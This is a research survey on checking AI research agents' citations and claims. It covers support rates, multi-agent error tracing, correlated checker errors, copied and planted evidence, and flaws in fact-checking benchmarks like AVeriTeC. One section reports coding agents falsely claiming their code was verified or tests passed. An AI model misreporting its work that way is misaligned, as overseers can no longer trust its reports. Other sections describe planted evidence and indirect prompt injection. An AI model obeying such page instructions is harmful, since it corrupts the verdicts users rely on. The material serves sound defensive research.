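| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For all 11, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to pages on the right topic, but the share of cited pages that supported the claims ranged from 39% to 77%. A reader who clicks on a few links and sees relevant pages will therefore trust the report too much. Newer models weren't always better, as the two versions of Claude Opus show. The three open models did worse, and each failed to produce a cited report for most questions.

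Onweller and colleagues then varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make before writing:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: supported | Claude Opus 4.6: supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

The scores for links and topics stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues think that the models lose track of which fact came from which page as the material grows. This is plausible, but a report based on more pages may also contain more sentences that combine several sources, which no single page would support. Another possible reason is that the scores for two calls rest on few citations.

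The measured support rates also depend on how much of each page the judge was given. The topic judge was given only 5,000 characters, less than two printed pages. Onweller and colleagues state no limit for the support judge. If it had the same limit, it would have rejected every sentence whose evidence came further down the page, and the true support rates could be much higher. A limit would explain why support rates fell as the agents searched more only if the later searches led to longer pages, such as scientific papers.

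The way the program pairs sentences with links could also lower the scores. When a link comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to every preceding sentence without its own link. This matches how many people cite, but the link in a model's report may apply only to the last sentence. The results are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how many sentences in a report lack support.

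### Which agent made the mistake

Many research systems use several agents. Searchers collect and summarise pages, researchers turn the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. At each handover, an agent can get a fact or its citation wrong. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced the errors in three open-source systems by comparing each agent's output with its input.

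One automatic method sorts errors into four kinds. An agent may write something that its inputs don't support, rely on an input that had no citation, leave out the citation, or cite only some of the sources the sentence needs. In a test on 50 sentences, the method chose the same label as human annotators for 76%.

In AI-Q, a system from Nvidia, the cited sources supported only 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation. In the other two systems, the figures were 28.5% and 7.1%. The orchestrator caused 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's reports. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were unsupported statements, and the rest were faulty citations for statements that its inputs did support.

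When Hirsch and colleagues sampled sentences from each of AI-Q's agents, they found mistakes in 31% of the orchestrator's sentences and 71% of the researcher agents', so the orchestrator is not the most error-prone agent. Tracing errors back from the finished report can make it look that way, because many of the researcher agents' sentences never reach the report. The tracing also stops at the first agent it finds at fault, so if a researcher agent and the orchestrator both mishandled a fact, the orchestrator gets the blame.

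Agents made far fewer mistakes when they summarised one document at a time. MS-Agent's single-document summaries had an error rate of 0.9%, while AI-Q's searchers, which summarised several documents together, made mistakes in 62% of sentences. Hirsch and colleagues therefore tried giving AI-Q's orchestrator the original snippets instead of the searchers' notes. On a larger set of questions, the share of sentences with supporting citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information helped about as much. With standard errors of around four points, either gain could be due to chance, but both changes are easy to make.

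Most citation checks run into problems when a page has changed, disappeared or gone behind a paywall. Hirsch and colleagues avoid this by comparing sentences with the page text saved in the system's own record.

### From supported to true

A sentence may be false even if its cited page supports it, and the report may leave out a better source that contradicts it. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that overlook such conflicts and rely on the sources they found first. Many important sentences also have no citation, because the agent drew them from several documents.

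A system has to search beyond a report's own sources to check whether the report's sentences are true. Testing such a system requires claims already known to be true or false, and Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found in *DeepFact* that even specialists have trouble providing them. The team recruited researchers with PhD-level expertise in fields such as public health and control theory. Each proposed six research questions in an area where they had published, then chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident checking.

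A quarter of the sentences the specialists received were hidden tests. Huang and colleagues made most of these by altering a real sentence to introduce an error of a kind research agents make, such as reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualifier. The others were narrow, correct claims that their cited source clearly supported. The specialists knew about the tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing them, but they got only 60.8% of them right.

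Huang and colleagues then changed the task. An agent checked the same claims, and wherever it disagreed with a specialist's verdict, the specialist compared the two arguments and kept the better one. They repeated this with two stronger agents. After these three audits, four rounds in all, the specialists' accuracy on the hidden tests had risen to 90.9%. The percentages for the first audit correspond to these numbers of claims:

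| Specialist alone | Agent | Specialist after the audit | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 64 |
| wrong | right | right | 32 |
| right | wrong | right | 19 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 16 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 8 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 4 |

The specialists accepted 32 good corrections and only four bad ones, so they weren't just deferring to the agent. After the audit they were right on 80% of the claims, compared with 73% for the agent and 61% for the specialists alone.

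These figures need care, though, because 120 of the 143 hidden claims were false, so answering "unsupported" every time would have been right on 84%. The 60.8% therefore mainly shows that specialists miss errors in plausible text, not how well they judge ordinary sentences. Some of the improvement could also come from becoming more suspicious.

The audits produced a test set of 944 claims from 20 reports. Huang and colleagues also built a checking agent, DeepFact-Eval. It reads the whole report for context, searches with several queries, summarises the documents it finds and then asks detailed follow-up questions about each one. If the evidence is still insufficient, it searches again. They compared it with other checkers on 621 of the claims, using GPT-4.1 for all of them:

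| Checker | Accuracy | Precision for "supported" | Recall for "supported" | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 71.9% | 37.0% | negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 76.3% | 40.6% | negligible |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 69.2% | 58.3% | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 66.7% | 98.9% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 76.4% | 89.0% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 85.7% | 88.2% | $1.16 |

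DeepFact-Eval beat SAFE by 27.5 points, and with GPT-5 it reached 87.2%. SAFE, VeriScore and FIRE did no better than always answering "supported", which would have been right for about 60% of the claims. They missed much of the evidence because they read only snippets, and the support for a scientific claim is often spread over a whole paper. GPT-Researcher, a report-writing agent that Huang and colleagues adapted, made the opposite mistake and accepted almost every claim.

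The comparison favours DeepFact-Eval because versions of it helped to decide the labels in the second and third audits. But the specialists had to approve each change, and the agent also did well on older test sets that it did not help to make, scoring 84.6% on SciFact and 82.0% on Factcheck-Bench. Its lead is therefore probably real, but may be smaller than 27.5 points.

At $1.16 per claim, checking a report with 200 claims would cost $232. Checking claims in groups of ten reduces the cost to $42 but lowers accuracy by seven points. A sensible compromise is to check every link and citation with a cheaper method and use the expensive agent for the sentences on which the report's conclusions depend.

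### Why a checker may share the author's errors

The first DeepFact audit corrected none of the 16 claims that the specialist and the agent both got wrong, because only disagreements lead to an audit. Shared errors are a particular danger when one model checks another, because models learn from much of the same text and tend to make the same mistakes.

Pavlíček and colleagues cite a study of 71 models in which, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random would have produced a match about 33% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) puts this figure at 87% for questions about Colombian law. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models make more similar errors when they come from the same developer or are more accurate. More accurate models may therefore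 be worse at catching one another's remaining mistakes.

Models are more likely to accept wrong answers when they check their own work. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models answered questions about medical images and then judged wrong answers without being told which model had written them. Depending on the model, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. At these ratios, a model that accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers would accept 37% to 68% of its own.

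The models judged the answers in a fresh conversation without being told who wrote them, so a new conversation alone doesn't make a check independent. This is probably because the misreading that produced an answer also makes that answer look right.

A different model is a better choice, but it may be less independent than it looks. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how general language models and decision models grade texts. The general models repeated nearly all the errors that one decision model made with high confidence, though human graders may also have disagreed on some of these cases. Pavlíček and colleagues also cite a study of 15 models in which errors were much harder to detect when a stronger model had written the text.

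Checking an answer against new evidence helps more than getting another opinion on it. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a survey that found that correction works when reliable feedback is available, but found no fair demonstration that models can generally correct themselves without outside information. The checker should therefore get the claim without the author's reasoning or notes, write its own queries and open the pages itself. If the author misread a table, a checker that sees only the author's summary of that table can't find the error.

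### When an agent describes its own work

Agents also make claims about what they have done, such as "I read all 12 studies" or "the tests pass". The evidence for or against these claims is in the record of the agent's actions, not on the web. This record lists each command, file change and page visit, along with its result.

Suppose a coding agent reports that it ran all the tests after its last change and that they passed:

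| What is in the complete record | Verdict |
|---|---|
| All 212 tests ran after the last change, and none failed. | supported |
| All 212 tests ran after the last change, and three failed. | refuted |
| All 212 tests passed, and then the agent edited two more files. | refuted |
| After the last change, the agent ran only the 12 tests for one file. | refuted |
| The tests ran after the last change, but the record doesn't include their results. | not enough information |

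If a complete record contains no test run after the last change, no one ran the tests after that change. The shorter claim "the tests pass" is harder to refute, because the tests might still pass if someone ran them. For that claim, the verdict based on the third and fourth records would be "not enough information".

*AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' final reports with such records in tasks that required building or improving other agents. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which described the work as complete. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or only partial success. In four of the nine, the agent said that its code worked or that it had verified the code, although the final version had never run. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, made such a claim about a file that differed from every version it had tested.

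This suggests checking claims of success first. The order of events also matters. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) accepts an agent's claim to have verified its code only if a relevant check followed the last change. In two versions of a system, 22 and 32 of 510 runs (4% and 6%) contained a claim that failed this test. These cases are few, but they are the ones in which a person is most likely to accept faulty code. An AI assistant did the review, so the counts may contain errors.

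Agents also conclude too much from checks they did run. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran a linter, a program that looks for likely mistakes in code, and filtered the output down to "Checked 236 files in 144ms." That line shows that the linter ran, but not whether it found problems. The paper recommends that reports state what an action established, not only that it happened.

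A report can reach the right conclusion and still misstate facts. In one test in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026), all 122 verdicts that agents delivered were right, but 16 responses misreported facts. A checker that looks only at the verdict would miss those mistakes, and someone might rely on them later.

The same method works for research agents, whose records include the pages they opened. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes an agent that opened a paper reporting a 2.8% improvement on a measure of image captioning but wrote 6.2% in its answer. A link check would have missed the error, since the page exists and is the right one. The checker caught it by comparing the answer with what the agent had seen.

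Outsiders often can't make this comparison, because developers don't publish the records. *Autonomous Research Agents* by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 24 systems and found released code for 83% of them, but the execution records or random seeds needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. A developer who wants others to trust an agent's reports should have the software save the record automatically and publish it with the report. The agent shouldn't write the record, because the record would then be just another of the agent's claims.

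## False, copied and planted evidence

An agent that judges evidence perfectly will still approve a false claim if the page it reads falsely supports that claim. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) calls this a critical failure mode of chat assistants that rely on untrustworthy sites.

A false page may repeat an honest mistake from another source. It may also be a machine-written article that only looks like reporting, or someone may have planted it to change the verdict.

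### Five copies of one report

Suppose the utility misread its meters, and a search for the claim returns five pages that all support it:

| Page | Clue to its origin | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| News agency | "the utility said on Monday" | the utility's press release |
| National newspaper | credits the agency | the utility's press release |
| Regional newspaper | same text as the agency, no credit | the utility's press release |
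| Television station's website | links to the regional newspaper | the utility's press release |
| Trade magazine | repeats a misprint from the press release | the utility's press release |

If the claim was as likely to be true as false beforehand, and each of the five pages were an independent report that is right 80% of the time, their agreement would make the claim 99.9% likely to be true. But all five rest on one press release. If that release has an 80% chance of being right, the claim is only 80% likely to be true, however many pages repeat it.

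Correcting for copied reports requires knowing where the reports came from. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves this for the simplest case, two reports that agree. If each report is 80% reliable, the claim is 80% likely to be true when one copies the other and 94% likely when they are independent. A rule that uses only what the reports claim and how reliable they are gives the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one.

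Copying is common in real news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) compared 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% were near-copies of an article from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample left out many of the matching articles. Most of the copies examined were news agency stories, articles shared between papers with the same owner, or licensed content.

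They then gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, so that the models could rely only on the reports. The table shows how often each model accepted the claims as true.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they are one source | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
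| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The two small models, Llama and phi4, treated copies as confirmation and ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any single report, so copies added little. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a single report 64% of the time. Three copies of one report should count the same as one, but with the note it rejected every claim, including true ones. None of these four models is among the strongest of 2026.

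Repetition can also outweigh a better source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two conflicting tables of facts and asked which was right. The models generally preferred a government agency to a newspaper, and a newspaper to a private person or a social media user. But when the social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 preferred it to the government's. Telling the models to ignore repetition did not help enough. Training one small model further and adding a prompt about credibility reduced the effect by up to 79%.

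An easier remedy may be to show the judge each text once, with a list of the outlets that carried it. When Schuster and colleagues showed the repeated table once, with both social media users named above it, the models still favored the government.

### Reducing copies to one source

Metales and colleagues tested a filter that links copies and shows the judge only the earliest report in each group. It links two articles if they share enough text, or if the later one contains few names, numbers or dates that the earlier one lacks. They inserted true and false claims into about 15,000 real articles and had phi4 judge them:

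| Claims | Accepted with all reports | Accepted with one report per group |
|---|---|---|
| False, copied word for word | 57% | 9% |
| False, reworded by a model | 67% | 14% |
| False, reworded with invented details | 67% | 34% |
| False, from two outlets that agreed on the lie | 62% | 61% |
| True | 51% | 49% |

The first row overstates how well the filter works, because the filter uses the same text comparison that originally found the copied articles. How many true claims are lost also depends on the model judging them. Llama 3.2 relied so heavily on repetition that the share of true claims it accepted fell by ten points once the copies were removed.

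The filter does much worse when a journalist rewrites a press release, because journalists usually add names and figures of their own. Comparing names and numbers identified only 17% of such articles. A system therefore also has to look for agency credits, shared owners, links and shared mistakes. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) counts one report as confirming another only if they share no author, model family or original source. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that answers from agents that search the same collection aren't fully independent either.

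Counting each source only once can go too far, though. Suppose two reporters from the same newspaper each read the utility's leak records. They share an employer, but one may catch a mistake that the other makes. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much three agreeing reports from one source are worth when each is right 65% of the time:

| Correlation between the reports' errors | Worth in independent reports |
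|---|---|
| 0 (errors are independent) | 3.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1.0 |

They then instructed four models to count each source once. When the errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their answers moved further from the correct probability. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse when the errors were independent, but it did better when the reports were exact copies. The instruction is right for reprints but not for separate work that merely shares a label.

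### Pages that look like reporting

Tracing copies doesn't help when a false article is original, and such articles are now cheap to produce. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports more than 15,000 AI-generated news sites in French alone.

*VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much work such articles make for a fact-checker, using misleading articles from seven models on 60 topics. Checking an article with an agent cost between 3 and 169 times as much as producing it. Some articles cited real institutions and government agencies but made claims that the agent couldn't verify without an expert or unpublished data. The right verdict on such a claim is "not enough information". Investigating every page this thoroughly would be too expensive, so an agent should concentrate on the pages that would change its verdict.

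People can produce convincing imitations too. In *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, written for the American broadcaster NPR in October 2026, Huo (2026) reported that ChatGPT was using sites of unknown origin, while Google's products avoided promoting them. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), NPR found that ChatGPT cited these sites in 19 answers about elections to the House of Representatives, about half of those in the test. NPR also found that one of the sites, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same candidate.

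Those stories could be accurate and still mislead, because readers would think they came from an independent newspaper. Each of the ten candidates whose sites NPR examined had a second site with opinion articles supporting them. An agent that counts domain names would find two outlets for each candidate, although outsiders don't know whether the two have different owners.

A news site's good reputation doesn't guarantee that its current articles are real reporting either. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026), in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, describe a company that bought legitimate news sites and filled them with AI-written articles under the names of invented writers. The company stopped publishing after their investigation, at least for a time, according to their follow-up, *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (2026). An agent that trusted one of these sites because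 of its earlier reporting would have kept trusting it after the sale.

### Evidence planted to change a verdict

*The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how far false evidence could move a model that starts out sceptical. It used 4,800 false claims, each with fabricated evidence, and seven models, counting one twice because it was run with and without reasoning. The models rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe).

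The evidence raised belief in the false claims by 93% on average. GPT-5's average rating rose from 1.94 to 3.91 on the hardest claims and from 1.19 to 2.86 on the easiest. The rise on the easiest claims was larger in percentage terms, but the model still leaned towards disbelief. A single piece of evidence raised GPT-5's ratings by 85%. The model tested both with and without reasoning gave higher ratings when it reasoned, perhaps because it worked out the consequences of the evidence without questioning it.

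The models were in an unusually weak position because they received the evidence and couldn't search for more. Experts found 89.5% of the fabricated evidence credible. A judge asked only to report what the passages support should answer "supported" here. The experiment shows that fabricated evidence can override what a model remembers when nobody checks the passages themselves.

Being able to search often doesn't protect an agent from false evidence. *DRNOISE* (2026) left the true records available and added one plausible document that directly stated a false answer. The accuracy of four search agents fell by 66 to 88 percentage points. The agents tended to accept the document's answer instead of checking it against the records.

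*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) found something similar in agents that write research reports. Whether the agents adopted a false conclusion depended on how authoritative the document seemed and how it was written. Its place in the search results had little effect, as did adding more documents after the first. Other models consistently recognised the same documents as misleading when their only task was to check them. Checks before and after the research reduced the problem but didn't end it, so the paper recommends checking evidence as it enters the agent's notes and again when the agent writes its conclusion.

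Planted evidence can also damage a fact-checking system before anyone asks it a question. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, studied a small neural network that learns to give verdicts from a collection of evidence. When planted passages made up 7.4% of a collection with six verdict labels, the F1 score fell by up to 46.9% in a single run, from 0.280 to 0.148. Averages over five runs fell by about as much. In a collection with three labels, where planted passages made up 3.1%, the largest fall was 15.2%.

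The planted passages were only in the network's training evidence, and the evidence in the final test was clean. The result therefore shows the harm that bad training material can do, but not how often planted pages would mislead a judge in actual use.

Their defence is a filter that takes 20 retrieved passages and drops the ten that fit worst with the others in meaning and vocabulary. It caught 70% to 86% of the planted passages, whereas dropping ten at random would catch half. On the six-label collection it recovered 73% to 80% of the lost F1, and it barely reduced performance when there were no planted passages. An older filter, which had caught 94% of a cruder kind of planted text, caught only 27% to 38% here. The new filter could fail in the same way, since the test included no attempts to evade it.

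Dropping the passage that disagrees with the others is also risky when many pages copy one mistake. If 15 pages repeat the Port Ellery press release and one contains the regulator's own measurements, the regulator's page may look like the outlier. A system should remove copies before it looks for outliers.

### Keeping one page from controlling the verdict

Some planted pages contain instructions to the model, such as which verdict to return. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. A checker should treat everything on a page as data and never follow instructions in it. It helps if the model that reads the pages can only return quotations and a verdict. An instruction addressed to the checker is also a good reason to distrust the page.

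This defence does not stop ordinary lies. Schlichtkrull (2025) argues in *Attacks by Content* that someone who wants to mislead an agent can simply publish false information, and a program that looks for hidden commands will not catch it. The agent has to check the content against other evidence, so fact-checking is part of its security.

Judging each passage separately prevents a planted passage from affecting how the others are judged. When the judge reads ten passages in one prompt, a planted one can change how it interprets the other nine. Schlichtkrull describes a method by Xiang and colleagues that protects genuine passages in this way as long as there is at least one, but he warns that the system may still base its answer on the planted ones.

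Judging each passage separately still misses any proof that depends on combining two passages. A reasonable compromise is to record the information in each passage and where it came from, group the passages by origin, and only then have the judge combine the facts. Ten planted pages with the same origin then count as one source if that origin can be traced, but still count as ten if it is hidden.

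### What it costs to rate sources

The most direct defence is to find out who is behind a page. *MEDIAREF* (2026) collects background checks on media outlets, which summarise matters such as an outlet's ownership, editorial practices, political leanings and record of accuracy. Schlichtkrull tested how much such information helps. He gave 19 models 60 invented documents meant to mislead the user and measured how many they passed on. These are four of the models:

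| Model | No protection | With a fact-check | With a warning about the source | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 15% | 2% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 43% | 12% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 45% | 25% | 7% |
| Command R+ | 98% | 77% | 38% | 32% |

For all 19 models, the warning about the source worked better than the fact-check. But every document was misleading, so a model that rejected everything would have got a perfect score. Gemini's reaction to the note about copies suggests that indiscriminate rejection is a real danger. Wan and colleagues' own defence, a warning about the intent behind the evidence, lowered GPT-5's rating of the hardest claims from 3.91 to between 2.81 and 3.51, depending on which model wrote the warning. But they report this only for false claims, so the lower ratings could also reflect indiscriminate rejection.

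Systems also can't use ratings for sources that nobody has rated. Many researchers rely on the website Media Bias/Fact Check, which *WildSEEK* (2026) describes as limited to Western sources. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) calls the site's ratings contested and centred on the English-speaking world. The same paper found that models which process images and text have built-in trust in particular news brands, so leaving out explicit ratings doesn't make a system neutral.

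Rating outlets by reliability does harm when a reliable outlet is wrong. Suppose a national newspaper is right 95% of the time and small local sites are right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, it takes eight local sites to outweigh the newspaper. This weighting is sensible on average, but in the 5% of cases where the newspaper is wrong, the system will repeat its mistake with high confidence. News agencies make this worse, because one agency's error can appear in a dozen well-rated newspapers on the same day.

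A filter that admits only well-rated outlets can also discard a little-known source that is right. The newspaper may have reprinted the Port Ellery press release, while a local blogger whose site has no rating read the leak records and found a cut of only 8%. The filter would then discard the only page based on the evidence. Schuster and colleagues make the related point that lobbyists can capture institutions, while people with little power may be more credible witnesses to what happens to them.

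An agent should therefore use a rating to decide how much checking a page needs, and should rate the origin of a claim separately from the outlet that carried it. The newspaper's 95% is based on its reporting in general, so it is little help in judging a press release that the newspaper reprinted. If the blog links to the leak records, the agent can open them, and the blog's reputation hardly matters.

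## Measuring a fact-checker, and errors in the tests

A fact-checker's score depends on the test as well as on the checker. A test can contain wrong labels or reject good evidence, and a system sometimes gets the right verdict without checking the claim.

### How the AVeriTeC score works

Most AVeriTeC claims are refuted, so a system can often be right just by guessing "refuted". The AVeriTeC score therefore counts a correct verdict only if the system's evidence covers enough of the evidence that annotators recorded.

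Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025), in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, describe the current rule. A language model splits the annotated evidence into single facts and decides which of them the system's evidence supports:

evidence recall = annotated facts that the system's evidence supports / all annotated facts

A system earns one point for a claim if the recall is above 0.5 and the verdict is right, and zero otherwise. Extra evidence carries no penalty, because it may be useful background. But only the first ten questions and answers count, so a system can't get a high score by submitting everything it finds.

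The 2024 contest used METEOR, which measures how closely the wording of two texts matches, not whether they state the same facts, and required a score of at least 0.25. This measure was easy to influence. Schlichtkrull and colleagues raised their baseline system's score by half a point just by submitting every question three times.

### A right verdict that earns nothing

One AVeriTeC claim was that foreign correspondents in China work in an open and free environment. The annotators refuted it with evidence that the Communist Party's Propaganda Department sends all media a daily notice with editorial guidelines and censored topics. A system in the 2024 contest refuted it with a survey in which nearly half of the correspondents had experienced interference, harassment and physical violence. The system's verdict was right, and a human rater gave its evidence top marks on every scale. But the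 automatic score was low because the system's evidence used different words from the annotators', and evidence that scores below 0.25 gets no credit.

The 2025 rule would probably give the same result. Suppose the model splits the annotated evidence into three facts: the government restricts journalists, the department sends a daily notice, and the notice lists censored topics. The survey supports at most the first, so recall is at most 0.33.

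This is unfair to the system, whose evidence is arguably better than the annotators'. The survey is about foreign correspondents, while the notice is about media in general. Such cases are probably common. People rated 198 samples of evidence from the 2025 contest and found 79% mostly or very relevant to the claim, but 41% covered little or none of the annotated evidence.

The scoring can also give a high score to evidence that differs from the annotators' on the facts. Another claim was that a newly qualified teacher in the UK earned £21,500 in 2010 and £22,000 in 2018. One system's evidence repeated those figures, while the annotators had found £21,588 and £23,720. The system's evidence still got a high score in 2024 because its wording was so similar to the annotators'.

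The rule is still worth having, because without it organisers can't tell checking from guessing. It also ranks whole systems reasonably well, since human ratings put the 2025 teams in a similar order. It is much less reliable for single claims, where the correlation between the evidence score and people's ratings of coverage was about 0.4 in 2025 and close to zero under the 2024 rule. Organisers can make the results fairer by reporting plain accuracy next to the score and having people read a sample of the evidence the rule rejected.

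### The contests from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, 21 teams entered and 18 beat the baseline, which scored 11%. InFact won with 63%, using GPT-4o. Most of the best systems relied on large commercial models, which many fact-checking organisations can't afford to run.

The 2025 contest therefore allowed only models with public weights. Each system had to run on a single graphics processor with 23 GB of memory and average no more than a minute per claim. It couldn't call any outside service, so it searched a stored collection of about 1,000 web addresses per claim. Seven teams took part and six beat the baseline's 20.2%. AIC CTU won with 33.2%, taking 54 seconds per claim. The fastest system, EFC, took seven seconds and scored 20.5%.

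The scoring rule, the claims and the permitted models all changed, so the fall from 63% to 33% doesn't show that systems got worse. Larger models would not necessarily have scored higher. When Akhtar and colleagues replaced Qwen3-14B with GPT-4o in the winning system, the system's score fell to 26.9%, though they had not adapted it to GPT-4o.

Searching the stored collection is easier than searching the open web, because the organisers built it partly by searching for the annotators' questions and answers, and then added the pages the annotators had used. On a sample of 20 claims, a search for the claim alone found complete evidence for six, while the organisers' full set of queries found it for 19. But one team found in 2024 that for 297 of the 500 development claims, the organisers' software had failed to copy the text of at least one annotated page correctly.

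Systems did worst on the two undecided labels:

| Annotated verdict | Share of 2025 claims | Average score, 2024 | Average score, 2025 | Best score, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| supported | 22.2% | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| refuted | 71.9% | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| not enough information | 4.2% | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| conflicting evidence | 1.7% | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The best score for conflicting evidence in 2025 amounts to one claim out of 17. Some teams never returned either label, which lowered their overall scores little because the two labels together cover only 6% of the claims.

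The scoring rule may be partly to blame, since the annotated evidence for an undecided claim can consist largely of unanswered questions, which leaves little to match. But the verdicts were poor too. People read the evidence the systems had returned and labeled it. The systems' verdicts matched those labels on 80% of the samples that people labeled supported and 77% of those they labeled refuted, but on only 24% of those with not enough information and 6% of those with conflicting evidence.

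Claims about numbers were also hard in 2025, averaging 0.16 compared with 0.30 for claims about events and properties. In 2024 both had averaged 0.29. Akhtar and colleagues think the new scoring rule contributed to the gap, which makes sense because comparing facts should reveal a wrong salary that word matching would miss. CheckThat!, another yearly contest, has a separate task for claims about numbers and times. According to Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026), in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, the 2026 edition adds a reasoning component to this task.

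A 2026 contest extended the AVeriTeC approach to claims that combine an image with text. As in AVeriTeC, a verdict counted only if the evidence was good enough. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, report that all six final entries beat the baseline and that the winner scored 54.6%. Simple designs did well. The third-placed system called GPT-5.1 once per claim, at an average cost of $0.013, and the fourth-placed system used no visual evidence in its search (*Proceedings of the Ninth Fact Extraction and VERification Workshop (FEVER)*, 2026).

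### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Even a fair scoring rule gives misleading results if the labels are wrong. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) audited 1,749 examples from 14 test sets, 11 of which make up LLM-AggreFact. Each example pairs a document with a claim labeled "supported" or "unsupported". Before the audit, the team used a model to remove claims that nobody could check without more context, such as "This is not considered overpopulation".

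The audit had three steps:

1. Four large models judged every example and explained their verdicts.
2. Where a verdict contradicted the label, another model checked whether the explanation was complete, consistent with the verdict and sound.
3. Two people examined each of the 344 examples that passed this check, which took about four minutes per example.

They found that 117 labels (6.7% of all examples) were wrong and another 159 examples (9.1%) were ambiguous. In the other 68 cases, the label was right and the model was wrong.

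Seo and colleagues sorted nearly all of the ambiguous examples into four kinds:

| Kind of ambiguity | Share | Document | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual: the document is incomplete or indirect | 37.7% | describes a fashion photographer called Richardson | Terry Richardson is a famous fashion photographer. |
| Linguistic: the wording has several meanings | 29.6% | "It was a joke, and no offense was meant" | The company apologised. |
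| Knowledge: the reader needs an outside fact | 20.1% | lists the phonetic symbol for the sound that Spanish writes as "ñ" | The language has the Spanish "ñ". |
| Numerical: the answer depends on precision | 10.1% | gives an average weight of 197.9 pounds | The average is around 198 pounds. |

Most readers would accept "around 198", so the last example is hardly ambiguous. Test designers could settle many such cases in advance with written rules on rounding, incomplete names and background knowledge. Without common rules, the 14 test sets may treat the same situation differently.

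Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous examples, and compared the models again. They scored the models by macro-F1 and included no worked examples in the prompts.

| Model | Before | Rank | After | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
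| Llama 3.3 70B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |

MiniCheck, the small specialised judge, had beaten OpenAI's o1 by 0.7 points but now trailed it by 4.2. It was only half a point from fourth place, a difference that could be due to chance.

The audit may also have favoured the large models. People examined only the examples on which at least one of four large models had contradicted the label, so every correction moved a label towards a large model's answer. Mistakes that the original annotators shared with all four models went unnoticed. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the comparison, but o1 probably makes some of the same mistakes as two of them, o3-mini and GPT-4o. The general finding is still convincing, because small gaps between models mean little when up to 16% of the examples have faults.

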